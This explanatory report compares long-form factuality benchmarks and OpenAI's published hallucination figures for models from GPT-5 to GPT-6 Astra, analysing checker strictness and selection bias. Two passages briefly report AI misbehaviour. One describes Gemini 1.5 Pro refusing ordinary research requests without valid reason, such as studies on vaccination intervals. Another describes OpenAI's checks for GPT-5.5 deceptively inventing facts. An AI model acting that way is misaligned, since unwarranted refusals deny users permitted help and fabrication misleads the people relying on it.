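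Both reasoning models were less precise on all six sets, but QwQ supplied more correct information. On LongFact, it added about 9 supported claims per answer, along with roughly 20 unsupported ones. DeepSeek-R1 supplied slightly less correct information than its predecessor, so longer and more detailed answers can't explain its lower score.

VeriScore's strictness probably exaggerates the gap. If its verdicts on all four models were wrong as often as in the audit by Amatya and colleagues, the average gap would shrink from 13 to 8 points for QwQ and from 10 to 6 points for R1. If the reasoning models mention more obscure but correct details, the gap would shrink further.

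A judge that compares whole answers may not detect the difference in factual precision. GPT-4o chose QwQ's answers over Qwen2.5's in 68% of comparisons, and R1's over V3's in 55%.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the subject matter of the training is the cause. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models mostly rewards correct solutions in mathematics and programming, and does nothing to discourage false details in a biography. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) makes a related argument about rewards that depend only on the final answer.

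Reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, however. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* also tested Qwen and Llama models that had only learned to imitate R1's reasoning from examples. These models also hallucinated more than the models they came from on three tests, though none of the three measures long-form precision.

The training sequence may matter as well. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) tested models on short factual questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Models trained to reason by imitation and then by reinforcement learning did better than their non-reasoning counterparts, while models trained with only one of the two methods did worse. DeepSeek-R1 had both stages and still lost precision on long answers, so the benefit may not extend beyond short questions.

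The models in these pairs are better matched than those in most comparisons between generations, but each still differs from its predecessor in more than its ability to reason. Chen and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct themselves. They first used examples to teach it to reason, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded factual precision and answers that a judge preferred to the original model's. Average precision on the six sets rose from 45% to 68%, and supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.

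Reasoning therefore does not necessarily lower precision, and the training reward can affect precision more than a large increase in model size. But Chen and colleagues used VeriScore for both the training reward and the final scores, although they ran it with different models in the two stages. Part of the 23-point gain may reflect claims that VeriScore tends to score favorably, and no human annotators checked the answers.

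## Benchmarks on open topics and real user questions

Biographies are unusually easy to check because most of their claims are names, dates, places and jobs, one Wikipedia page covers most of those claims, and nearly every sentence is about the same person. These advantages disappear when a user asks for travel advice, an explanation of a court ruling or help with a programming library.

Song and colleagues tested 16 models on several kinds of long answer and found that models that scored well on biographies did not necessarily score well elsewhere. In *Only Say What You Know*, for example, Llama-3.1-8B beat Qwen3-14B on biographies, but Qwen led on the other four prompt sets by about 5 to 15 points on a combined measure of precision and recall.

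### Where the prompts come from

Wei and colleagues built LongFact by choosing 38 topics by hand and prompting GPT-4 to write one question at a time, with ten examples in each prompt. Some of the 2,280 questions are about a concept, and the others are about a specific thing, such as the International Monetary Fund. Later papers often use only 250 of the questions about specific things, as *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) does.

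For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) extracted names of people, places, products and other entities from WildChat, a public log of a million chatbot conversations. They removed ambiguous names and collected web pages on the rest through Google. For 52% of the names, these pages did not include a Wikipedia article. Every prompt asks the model to say in a paragraph what it knows about the entity, so only the subjects come from users.

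*FactBench* uses real user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another log of a million conversations. After cleaning, the log contained 294,333 different English prompts. A program grouped these by topic and discarded almost half because they fitted no group. A language model judged 46% of the rest verifiable, meaning that a Google search could show whether the answer was right. Two models then rated how clear and widely useful each prompt was, and filtering by those ratings left 4,200 prompts.

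The last step selected about 1,000 prompts whose logged answers had the highest hallucination scores:

score = (unsupported claims + 0.5 × undecidable claims) ÷ √(verifiable claims)

An undecidable claim is one that the search results neither confirm nor refute. It counts as half an error because people who examined 570 such claims found 57% of them factual. The square root makes longer answers score higher at the same error rate. If a fifth of the claims are unsupported and the rest supported, an answer with 10 claims scores 0.63 and one with 40 claims scores 1.26. The selection therefore favours prompts that produce long answers as well as inaccurate ones.

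For FACTORY, Chen and colleagues had language models write prompts from Wikipedia titles and retrieved passages. They kept a prompt only if Llama models answered it with a precision below 60%. Then 39 people spent about five minutes on each prompt, checking that it asked for facts, made sense by itself, had an answer in trustworthy public sources and would have the same answer in later years. They edited or rejected about a fifth of the prompts. The final set has 10,156 prompts, including one about the challenges Benni McCarthy faced in his first seasons as head coach of Cape Town City FC and how the team did in league and cup.

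For *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) chose fields in which mistakes have serious consequences. The benchmark has 250 opening questions each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers.

| Set | Source of the prompts | Size | Main filter | Checker |
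|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | GPT-4, on 38 topics | 2,280 | no human review | SAFE |
| WildHallucinations | names in real conversations | 7,917 | unambiguous names with usable web pages | FActScore's method, with web pages as the source |
| FactBench | first messages in real conversations | 1,000 | verifiable, useful, and badly answered in the log | VERIFY, with repeated Google searches |
| FACTORY | language models, from Wikipedia titles | 10,156, of which 421 "hard" | low precision from Llama models, then human review | human annotators |
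| HalluHard | law, research, medicine and programming | 950 | expert review | a judge that can read cited sources in full |

These filters make the prompts more difficult and the answers easier to check, but they also make the sets less typical of what people ask. Only about one in 300 of the cleaned prompts passed FactBench's filters. Choosing prompts by low scores can also select for checker errors, because a prompt looks difficult if the checker can't find evidence for a correct answer. Such errors can't be the main reason FACTORY is hard, since people searching the web also failed to find support for about a quarter of the claims.

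### Opinions, advice and changing facts

Many real questions have no single correct answer. One of FactBench's hard prompts is about which countries are strongest in the video game *Civilization 5*. A checker will find little evidence for or against the answer, so the model's precision falls even if the answer is reasonable. Chen and colleagues found that 16% of FactBench's hard prompts contain words such as "best" or "top". *VeriFact* (2025) removed questions with many valid answers, such as a request for the top ten restaurants in Tokyo, and kept 649 of FactBench's prompts.

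Opinions in an answer can also affect a comparison when the question is factual. In *FactBench*, Llama-3.1-405B had fewer unsupported claims than the 70B version but lower precision, because more of its claims were undecidable. The larger model used more evaluative words. For example, it called a Debian manual "a solid foundation" for learning the basics, while the smaller one called it a guide to the basics. The checker accepted the smaller model's description but found the larger model's undecidable. A separate classifier labelled 9.4% of the larger model's claims subjective, and 7.5% of the smaller one's. The difference in precision may therefore be due more to style than to knowledge.

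Requests for advice also make it hard to distinguish caution from unhelpfulness. When asked for restaurants in the Chinese city of Fuzhou, GPT-4o gave a list that *FactBench* classes as entirely hallucinated, while Gemini 1.5 Pro asked about cuisine, budget and neighbourhood. Precision does not reward such questions. Gemini declined almost 10% of the hard prompts, and a manual review found no valid reason for a quarter of its refusals. In one case, it treated a request for studies on the interval between COVID vaccinations as a request for medical advice.

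Model-written prompts have different flaws. Chen and colleagues point to a LongFact question about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494. A truthful answer is that it had none. Another question is about Emilia Chico, who is not well known.

Facts that change over time cause errors even when the question is clear. One FactBench prompt asks for the latest 50 versions of the Linux kernel, so a correct answer from 2024 would be wrong today. WildHallucinations uses web pages that Zhao and colleagues collected in advance, so the evidence is the same for every model, but a newer model could lose points for information more recent than the pages. Zhao and colleagues planned regular updates, and *FactBench* describes plans to add prompts from new logs every year and retest the old ones on current models.

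Web pages can also contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues examined 119 claims that their checker had rejected, all from two models with web search. In 52 cases the model had retrieved the right information but misreported it, and in 33 the checker was wrong. Another 21 involved contradictory web pages, such as one that described a Microsoft researcher as a deputy managing director and another that described the same person as an assistant managing director. Only one case involved outdated information, but the study appeared soon after the pages were collected.

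### Differences between domains

WildHallucinations uses the same checker for every domain, so precision can be compared across them. Zhao and colleagues tested 15 models and published precision for the five domains with more than 500 entities each. Seven of the models show the pattern.

| Model | People | Culture | Geography | Computing | Finance | Prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
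| Claude 3 Haiku | 94.4% | 93.8% | 92.8% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 94.6% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 91.1% | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.1% | 92.6% | 92.2% | 91.8% | 89.4% | 97% |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.5% | 88.7% | 89.6% | 89.4% | 86.2% | 88% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 75.6% | 89.7% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 95% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.1% | 79.0% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 81.3% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% | 86.0% | 81.6% | 99% |

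People were the hardest domain for 13 of the 15 models, so biographies are hard to write accurately even though they are easy to check. They also exaggerate the differences between models. GPT-4o led Mistral-7B by 29 points on people but only 8 on computing, and led GPT-3.5 by 8 points on people but about 2 in every other domain.

The order of the models also changes across domains. Llama-3-8B was 8 points ahead of Mistral-7B on people and slightly behind it on computing and finance. Llama-3-70B led Mixtral-8x22B on people and trailed it in the other four domains. Abstention may explain part of this, since each Llama model declined more prompts than the model it was compared with.

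Claude 3 Haiku came first overall because it declined more than a quarter of the prompts, which were probably the harder ones. On the 5,891 entities that all of the top five models described, GPT-4o led with 95.1% and Haiku had 93.7%.

Although GPT-4o's precision was 95%, only 39.7% of its answers had no claims rejected by the checker. If rejections were independent, an answer of average length (27 claims) would have none about 26% of the time, so they must be concentrated in some answers. The true share of answers without errors is probably higher than 39.7%, because a manual review of three models found that 19% to 27% of the rejected claims were correct.

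Precision was also lower for rare names and for entities without a Wikipedia page. Models with web search lost less precision on rare names, but Sonar-Large, a search model from Perplexity, produced fewer fully correct answers with search on than with it off.

### Why a near-perfect LongFact score does not carry over

OpenAI's GPT-5 models get about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact, even without web access. On HalluHard, Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5 with reasoning failed on 47% of claims about legal cases and 87% of claims about research.

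| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 77% | 97% | 95% | 71% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 91% | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 47% | 87% | 84% | 41% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 79% | 73% | 37% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
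| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 84% | 86% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

The first three columns give claim-level rates, but the programming column gives the share of answers with at least one invented package, function or argument, so the average mixes two measures. Claude with search averages 31% and GPT-5.2 with search averages 46% on the three claim-level domains alone.

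Much of the gap between LongFact and HalluHard comes from how they define an error. HalluHard requires models to cite a source for every factual claim. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist, if any detail of the citation is wrong, or if the source supports only part of the claim. A true statement with the wrong page number counts as a hallucination. A model without web access has to produce both the fact and its source from memory, so a hallucination rate of 84% does not mean that 84% of the claims are false.

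For research questions, Fan and colleagues reported wrong references separately from claims that the cited source didn't support. Web search cut wrong references from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and from 39% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.5. Unsupported claims remained far more common, at 52% for GPT-5.2 and 30% for Claude. One such claim correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA but described its questions as time-sensitive, although according to the paper their answers must not change over time. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from search results, so Claude's lower rate of unsupported claims may be partly due to its choice of sources.

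The questions also differ in how much choice they leave the model. A model asked for an overview of the International Monetary Fund can pick facts that thousands of web pages repeat, but a question about one coach's first seasons leaves it far fewer options. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing 100 hard FACTORY prompts with general questions about the names in them. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more precise, but still did worse than models usually do on older prompt sets. The models therefore lacked some of the basic knowledge and also had trouble with the specific combinations of facts in the original prompts.

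Obscure subjects are especially difficult because models often have some information about them. Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about real but little-known artworks and papers and others about invented ones. Models tended to decline questions about the invented items and guess about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess about real items because those items left traces in the training data.

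Instructions can lower precision even on easy prompts. In the human evaluation of FACTORY, Chen and colleagues told every model to include as many names, numbers and dates as possible, and precision on LongFact was about 90%. Such an instruction invites more mistakes than an ordinary request. It probably explains part of the difference from OpenAI's 1% error rate, although the models and checkers also differed.

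### Claims that need expert sources

Huang and colleagues found that even specialists have difficulty checking a specialist claim against everything published on the subject. HalluHard checks only whether a named source supports the claim, which is easier but can't show whether the source is outdated or disputed.

Two postgraduate students needed about ten hours to check some 120 research claims from ten answers. HalluHard's judge agreed with them on 97% of the references and 88% of the content, compared with 94% and 82% for SAFE. But a judge that rejected every claim would have come close to 88% on content if the ten answers were typical of the models without web search, which all failed on at least 75% of their research claims.

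Without reasoning, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 had a failure rate 12 points lower than GPT-5's on research questions and 20 points lower on medical guidelines. More recent training data can't explain this, because Fan and colleagues used papers and guidelines that were public before either model's training data ended. Reasoning lowered the average failure rate by 5 points for GPT-5.2 and 7 for GPT-5. DeepSeek scored 77% with reasoning and 76% without.

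### Errors carried into later answers

Single-question tests miss mistakes that a model repeats later in a conversation. In HalluHard's legal, research and medical conversations, failure rates rose from the first answer to the third. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, since a model takes the whole conversation as input for each new answer.

GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of the 166 wrong references (20%) from its first research answers in later answers, while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%). Repetition can therefore explain only part of the increase in the failure rate. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, because the model playing the user had instructions to ask specific questions that built on the discussion. To separate the two causes, researchers could correct the first answer before asking the second question and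 see whether the failure rate still rises.

In programming conversations, failure rates fell with each successive answer. The conversations often began with a request to build something and moved on to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to invent a package or an argument.

### How far rankings survive

Large differences between models usually hold across prompts, but small ones often do not. *FactBench* sorts its prompts into three tiers by the strength of the model that originally answered them. The table shows precision as measured by VERIFY, FactBench's own checker.

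| Model | Hard | Moderate | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 80.7% | 91.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 75.2% | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 79.9% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.8% | 78.0% | 89.9% |
| Command R+ | 73.2% | 80.7% | 91.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.1% | 75.8% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68.6% | 75.1% | 86.6% |

The two Llama models came last in every tier. Among the other five, Command R+ rose from fifth place on the hard prompts to second in the other tiers, and Mistral Large 2 overtook GPT-4o on the easy prompts. The leading models' scores are so close that these changes could be due to chance.

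Measured precision depended more on the checker than on the model. On the hard prompts, GPT-4o's precision was 57% with the FActScore method, 67% with SAFE, 76% with VERIFY and 87% with Factcheck-GPT, which relies on its own memory when it finds no evidence. Llama-3.1-70B also scored narrowly higher than GPT-4o with the FActScore method. No checker was clearly best when compared with human labels. Factcheck-GPT was generally the most accurate on single claims, but VERIFY's scores for whole answers followed human judgements most closely.

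On HalluHard, larger and newer OpenAI models did better in all four domains. Of the two search-equipped models, Claude Opus 4.5 had a much lower failure rate on research and medicine, while GPT-5.2 had a lower rate on programming.

### Which sets still separate frontier models

LongFact is no longer useful for ranking the best models because their error rates are near 1%, and the difference between two models can be smaller than the checker's false-alarm rate. FactBench's easy and moderate prompts are nearly too easy for this as well, since Chen and colleagues found precision above 90% on them in 2025. Models score lower on its hard prompts, but partly because some of those prompts ask for opinions.

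Precision on FACTORY's hard prompts was only around 60% in 2025. The prompts are a better test of whether frontier models have improved than of which one is best, since the human-checked samples are small. Other kinds of test also still show differences. In August 2026, the best of 14 models scored 58.7% on Chen and colleagues' completeness benchmark, and The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra.

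Of the five sets, HalluHard is the best suited to comparing frontier models in late 2026. Its original results cover models released through December 2025, whose average failure rates ranged from 30% to 85%. Newer models may do much better, but each domain with claim-level scores supplies up to 1,500 claims per model, probably enough to distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of 15%.

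## Developers' measurements from release to release

Independent researchers test models on prompts they write themselves or take from old public logs. A developer can also use recent conversations with its own customers, and can compare a new model with its predecessor before release. OpenAI has published such comparisons for most of its main models since August 2025. Nobody else can repeat them because the conversations are private. OpenAI also decides which results to publish.

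### GPT-5 on real conversations

The GPT-5 family included gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model that succeeded o3, and gpt-5-main, a faster model that succeeded GPT-4o. OpenAI compared each with its predecessor on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. To look for errors, it used a grading model whose judgments matched people's on 75% of claims. OpenAI also published the number of correct claims per answer, so readers can work out the number of false ones.

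| | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with a minor or major error | 4.5% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 12.9% |
| Answers with at least one major error | 4.8% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 20.6% |
| Correct claims per answer | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| False claims per answer (calculated) | 0.34 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 1.01 |

If an answer has *c* correct claims and a share *e* of all its claims is wrong, the number of false claims is

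c × e ÷ (1 − e)

For o3, that is 7.7 × 0.127 ÷ 0.873, or about 1.12. The formula holds if OpenAI pooled the claims from all answers before calculating the error rate. If it averaged the error rates of individual answers instead, the true counts would differ somewhat.

Per answer, the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking made 70% fewer false claims than o3 (about 0.8 fewer) and 6% fewer correct ones (0.5 fewer). The faster model, gpt-5-main, made 38% fewer false claims than GPT-4o (about 0.4 fewer) and 13% fewer correct ones (0.9 fewer). The drop in false claims was therefore larger than the drop in correct ones for gpt-5-thinking, but smaller for gpt-5-main.

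Shorter answers account for only about a tenth of the drop in false claims per answer from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, and about a third of the drop from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main. These estimates assume that each older model kept its error rate but wrote shorter answers, with only as many correct claims as its successor's. Under that assumption, o3 would have made 0.07 fewer false claims per answer, and GPT-4o 0.13 fewer.

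The errors that remained in gpt-5-thinking's answers may also have been less serious. Per 100 answers, it made about 34 false claims, and 4.8 answers contained a major error, so at least 14% of its false claims were major. For each of the other three models, the minimum is about 20%. The true shares could be higher, because one answer can contain several major errors.

### GPT-5 on LongFact and biographies

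OpenAI also tested the GPT-5 models on the public FActScore prompts and on LongFact's questions about concepts and about specific objects, with o3 as the checker. Without web browsing, the models had the following claim-level error rates.

| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
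| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |

The rows for gpt-5-thinking and o3 are reliable because OpenAI states that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 on all three sets. The other rows are less certain because they rely on the apparent order of the models in the chart's legend, though GPT-4o's figure is consistent with the earlier study of answer length, in which GPT-4o's biographies had a factual precision above 90%.

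If the rows are right, GPT-5's large gains on these prompts were over OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. GPT-4o, which is older than o3, already got only about 1% of LongFact claims wrong. In biographies, o3 had more than four times GPT-4o's error rate, which fits the loss of precision that Chen and colleagues found in reasoning models from other companies. GPT-5's reasoning model no longer had this weakness.

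In real ChatGPT conversations, by contrast, o3 and GPT-4o had almost the same error rate, and gpt-5-main's was a quarter lower than GPT-4o's. On the public prompts, gpt-5-main was no better than GPT-4o overall and slightly worse on biographies. Browsing may explain part of the difference, since the models could search the web in the ChatGPT test but not in the test on public prompts. With browsing, gpt-5-thinking again made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 on the public prompts.

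Although o3 graded its own biographies, it rejected almost a quarter of the claims in them, so its grading can't have been very lenient.

The smaller models probably improved mainly by leaving out claims they were unsure of. On SimpleQA's short questions, without web access, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and o4-mini 24%, so the newer model apparently knew no more. But it answered only 26% incorrectly, compared with 75% for o4-mini, because it declined about half of the questions. In biographies, the same caution would remove many false claims but might also remove correct ones. OpenAI published neither claim counts nor abstention rates for the biography prompts.

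### GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) contains no factuality results, but a month later OpenAI used GPT-5.1 as the baseline for GPT-5.2. *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) lists the share of ChatGPT answers without errors.

| Answers with errors | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
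| With web search | 8.8% | 6.1% | −31% |
| Without web search | 12.7% | 12.0% | −6% |

OpenAI's headline figure, 30% fewer answers with errors, comes from the test with search. Without search, the two models performed almost equally. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have improved mainly at finding and using evidence, and much less at recalling facts.

Both models ran at their highest reasoning setting, which was higher for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1. Part of the gain may come from longer reasoning, so people who use lower settings may not see all of it. OpenAI does not give a sample size. If it used 1,000 queries per model, a difference of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance, and one of 2.7 points would be only just outside the margin of error.

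OpenAI described the result more cautiously in the technical report it published on the same day. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking performs "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors on representative prompts. The news site Aigazine gives these values for the charts:

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
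| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The 8.8% for GPT-5.1 matches the announcement, and the 5.8% for GPT-5.2 is close to the announcement's 6.1%. This agreement makes the values more credible and suggests that the "errors" in the announcement are major errors only. The values should not be read as a continuation of the August test, in which the same GPT-5 model had 4.5% of its claims wrong and a major error in 4.8% of answers.

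If Aigazine's values are right, GPT-5.1 was slightly less accurate than GPT-5. It was also the release for which OpenAI published no factuality results at launch. One case doesn't show that OpenAI withholds bad results, but when a developer can skip a release, its published results may suggest smoother progress than the models really made.

OpenAI also used a language model to select prompts from five fields: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. With browsing, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong in each field. In HalluHard, 36% of the same model's claims about legal cases failed, even with reasoning and web search, but HalluHard also counts faulty citations as errors, so both figures can be right. Ordinary users' legal questions are probably much more like OpenAI's prompts than HalluHard's, which seem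 closer to a lawyer's requests for precedents.

### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

From March 2026, OpenAI's main comparisons used conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error.

| Model | Compared with | False claims | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | GPT-5.2 | 33% less likely | 18% less likely |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.4 | 23% less likely | 3% fewer |
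| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | GPT-5.5 | – | slightly fewer |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | substantially fewer |

The figures for GPT-5.4 come from OpenAI's announcement of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no section on hallucinations among its baseline evaluations.

The two GPT-5.4 figures are consistent with answers that contain about as many claims as GPT-5.2's. If GPT-5.2 made 15 independent claims per answer on these conversations and got 10% of them wrong, 79% of its answers would contain at least one error. If GPT-5.4 also made 15 claims per answer, each 33% less likely to be false, 65% of its answers would contain an error. That is a relative fall of 19%, close to the 18% that OpenAI reports.

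GPT-5.5's figures are not. Starting again from 15 claims with 10% wrong, a 23% lower error rate would reduce the share of faulty answers by about 12% if the number of claims stayed the same. OpenAI found a reduction of only 3%. The number of claims *n* that fits both figures follows from

1 − (1 − 0.077)^n = 0.97 × (1 − 0.9^15)

which gives *n* ≈ 18. GPT-5.5 would then make about 1.4 false claims per answer instead of 1.5, and about 17 correct ones instead of 13.5. If 5% of the earlier claims had been wrong, the result would be 19 claims per answer, and if 20% had been wrong, it would be 16.

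OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the same explanation, that GPT-5.5 tends to make more factual claims per answer. In the report's health tests, its answers were 2% longer than GPT-5.4's on one set of questions and 15% longer on a set for clinicians. In the example with 18 claims, the user gets about a quarter more correct information but has almost the same chance of encountering an error.

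OpenAI's wording is loose, however. It describes GPT-5.5's claims as 23% "more likely to be factually correct", which literally means that factual precision rose by 23%. This is possible only if GPT-5.4's precision was 81% or lower. If it was 75%, it would have risen to 92%, and the error rate would have fallen by more than two thirds. A model that had made 15 claims per answer would then have to make 39 to give only 3% fewer faulty answers. OpenAI more likely meant that a claim was 23% less likely to be false, which is how it had described GPT-5.4's improvement.

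If both comparisons used the same conversations, their improvements can be multiplied, which gives a drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 of about 48% in the claim-level error rate but only about 20% in the share of answers with an error. Longer answers are one reason for the gap. Another is that most answers to difficult prompts contain at least one error, and removing some errors often leaves others. With 15 claims per answer, cutting the claim-level rate by a third reduces faulty answers by 19% if the rate starts at 10%, but by 31% if it starts at 1%. Users may therefore notice more improvement on everyday prompts, where errors are rarer, than these percentages suggest.

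### Why flagged conversations favour the newer model

A test made of one model's failures puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose two models of equal quality answer the same 1,000 questions:

| Questions | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | wrong | wrong |
| 40 | wrong | right |
| 40 | right | wrong |
| 870 | right | right |

In a hypothetical case, an older and a newer model each get 90 questions wrong, and 50 of these are the same questions. If users flag all the older model's errors and the developer builds a test from them, the older model fails all 90 questions and the newer one fails only 50. The newer model appears to make 44% fewer errors although it is no better. The test leaves out the 40 questions that only the newer model gets wrong, because nobody had used that model yet when users flagged the errors.

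A model can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next, so some errors are due to chance. Running the older model again removes the part of the bias that comes from these errors. OpenAI apparently does this, since it takes its comparison values from the latest versions of earlier models. But a new run doesn't remove the bias from questions that the older model consistently gets wrong and the newer one doesn't.

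The size of the bias in OpenAI's figures also depends on which model made the flagged errors. OpenAI mentions only users of its "prior models", without naming the models. If most of the errors came from GPT-5.2, the comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would be badly biased. The comparison between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would be less biased, because neither model would have made most of the errors. Some bias might remain, because GPT-5.4 may share more of GPT-5.2's gaps in knowledge than GPT-5.5 does.

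Users can also flag only the errors they notice. They can easily spot a wrong opening time or a broken link to a source, but usually not a plausible false detail about an unfamiliar subject. A model could therefore do well on the flagged conversations and still make many errors that users miss.

OpenAI describes these conversations as especially prone to hallucination, and in its report on GPT-6 Astra, it expects the absolute error rates to be much higher than in ordinary use. That warning doesn't cover the bias towards the newer model, which affects the difference between the error rates. OpenAI puts that difference in its announcements.

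OpenAI also checked GPT-5.5 for several kinds of deceptive behaviour, including inventing facts, on prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. Invented facts appeared to be more common with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects that many of these cases were false positives caused by the software that removes personal details from conversations, and that this may have affected the two models differently.

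The check doesn't measure factual precision, because a model can get a fact wrong without fabricating it. It is still a reason not to assume that GPT-5.5's gains on flagged conversations extend to ordinary ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI describes the rate of fabricated facts as very low and warns that the judge model is less precise for this category.

### Three prompt sets for ChatGPT's everyday models

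The best evidence on the size of the bias comes from OpenAI's tests of the faster models that answer most ChatGPT questions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), these tests use three sets of prompts:

- prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts
- conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged errors
- difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, where errors could do serious harm.

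Only the second set consists of known failures. OpenAI chose the other two for their subject matter, so they should be less biased towards the newer model. However, OpenAI warns that none of the three shows how often errors occur in normal use.

GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, improved on GPT-5.3 Instant on all three measures. The Verge (2026) quotes OpenAI's figures for two of them, 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on the high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on the flagged conversations. The gain was larger on the high-stakes prompts, which OpenAI had not selected for earlier failures.

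"Fewer hallucinated claims" could mean a lower error rate or just fewer claims. Shorter answers probably don't explain the drop, because in OpenAI's health tests GPT-5.5 Instant's answers were longer than its predecessor's, by 11% on general questions and 21% on questions for clinicians.

In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with new versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares both with GPT-5.5 Instant.

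| Reduction in factual error rates | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with many facts | about 60% | about 30% |
| Flagged conversations | about 60% | about 30% |
| High-stakes prompts | about 60% | over 60% |

Both newer models improved about as much on the flagged conversations as on the representative ones. If selection had strongly favoured them, their gains should have been larger on the flagged conversations. The bias was therefore probably small in this comparison, perhaps because many of the flagged errors came from models older than GPT-5.5 Instant. The comparison doesn't show how large the bias was for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, because OpenAI reported their claim-level results only on flagged conversations.

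Shorter answers may explain some of Sol's gain. Sol's answers to OpenAI's general health questions were 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's, although its answers to the questions for clinicians were 4% longer. Shorter answers alone would lower the response-level rate but not the claim-level rate, and OpenAI does not specify which of the two fell by 60%.

Together, the May and August results suggest rapid progress on high-stakes prompts. If the two tests were comparable, Sol's error rate would be about a fifth of GPT-5.3 Instant's on these prompts (0.475 × 0.4 = 0.19) and about a quarter on flagged conversations.

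### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had released an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous flagship, and describes only a slight reduction in errors. The 60% reduction in August was larger mostly because the baseline was GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model that runs with little reasoning. A percentage improvement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how good the earlier model was.

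In the July test, OpenAI measured the share of answers in the flagged conversations that had any factual error and the share that repeated the specific error the user had flagged. Sol did only slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the first measure but significantly better on the second.

These results are compatible with a model that replaces old errors with new ones. In an invented example, 60% of GPT-5.5's answers contain an error and 30% repeat the flagged one, while the shares for Sol are 57% and 15%. The share of answers whose only errors are new then rises from 30% to 42%. OpenAI doesn't give the rates in its text, so the real shift could be much smaller.

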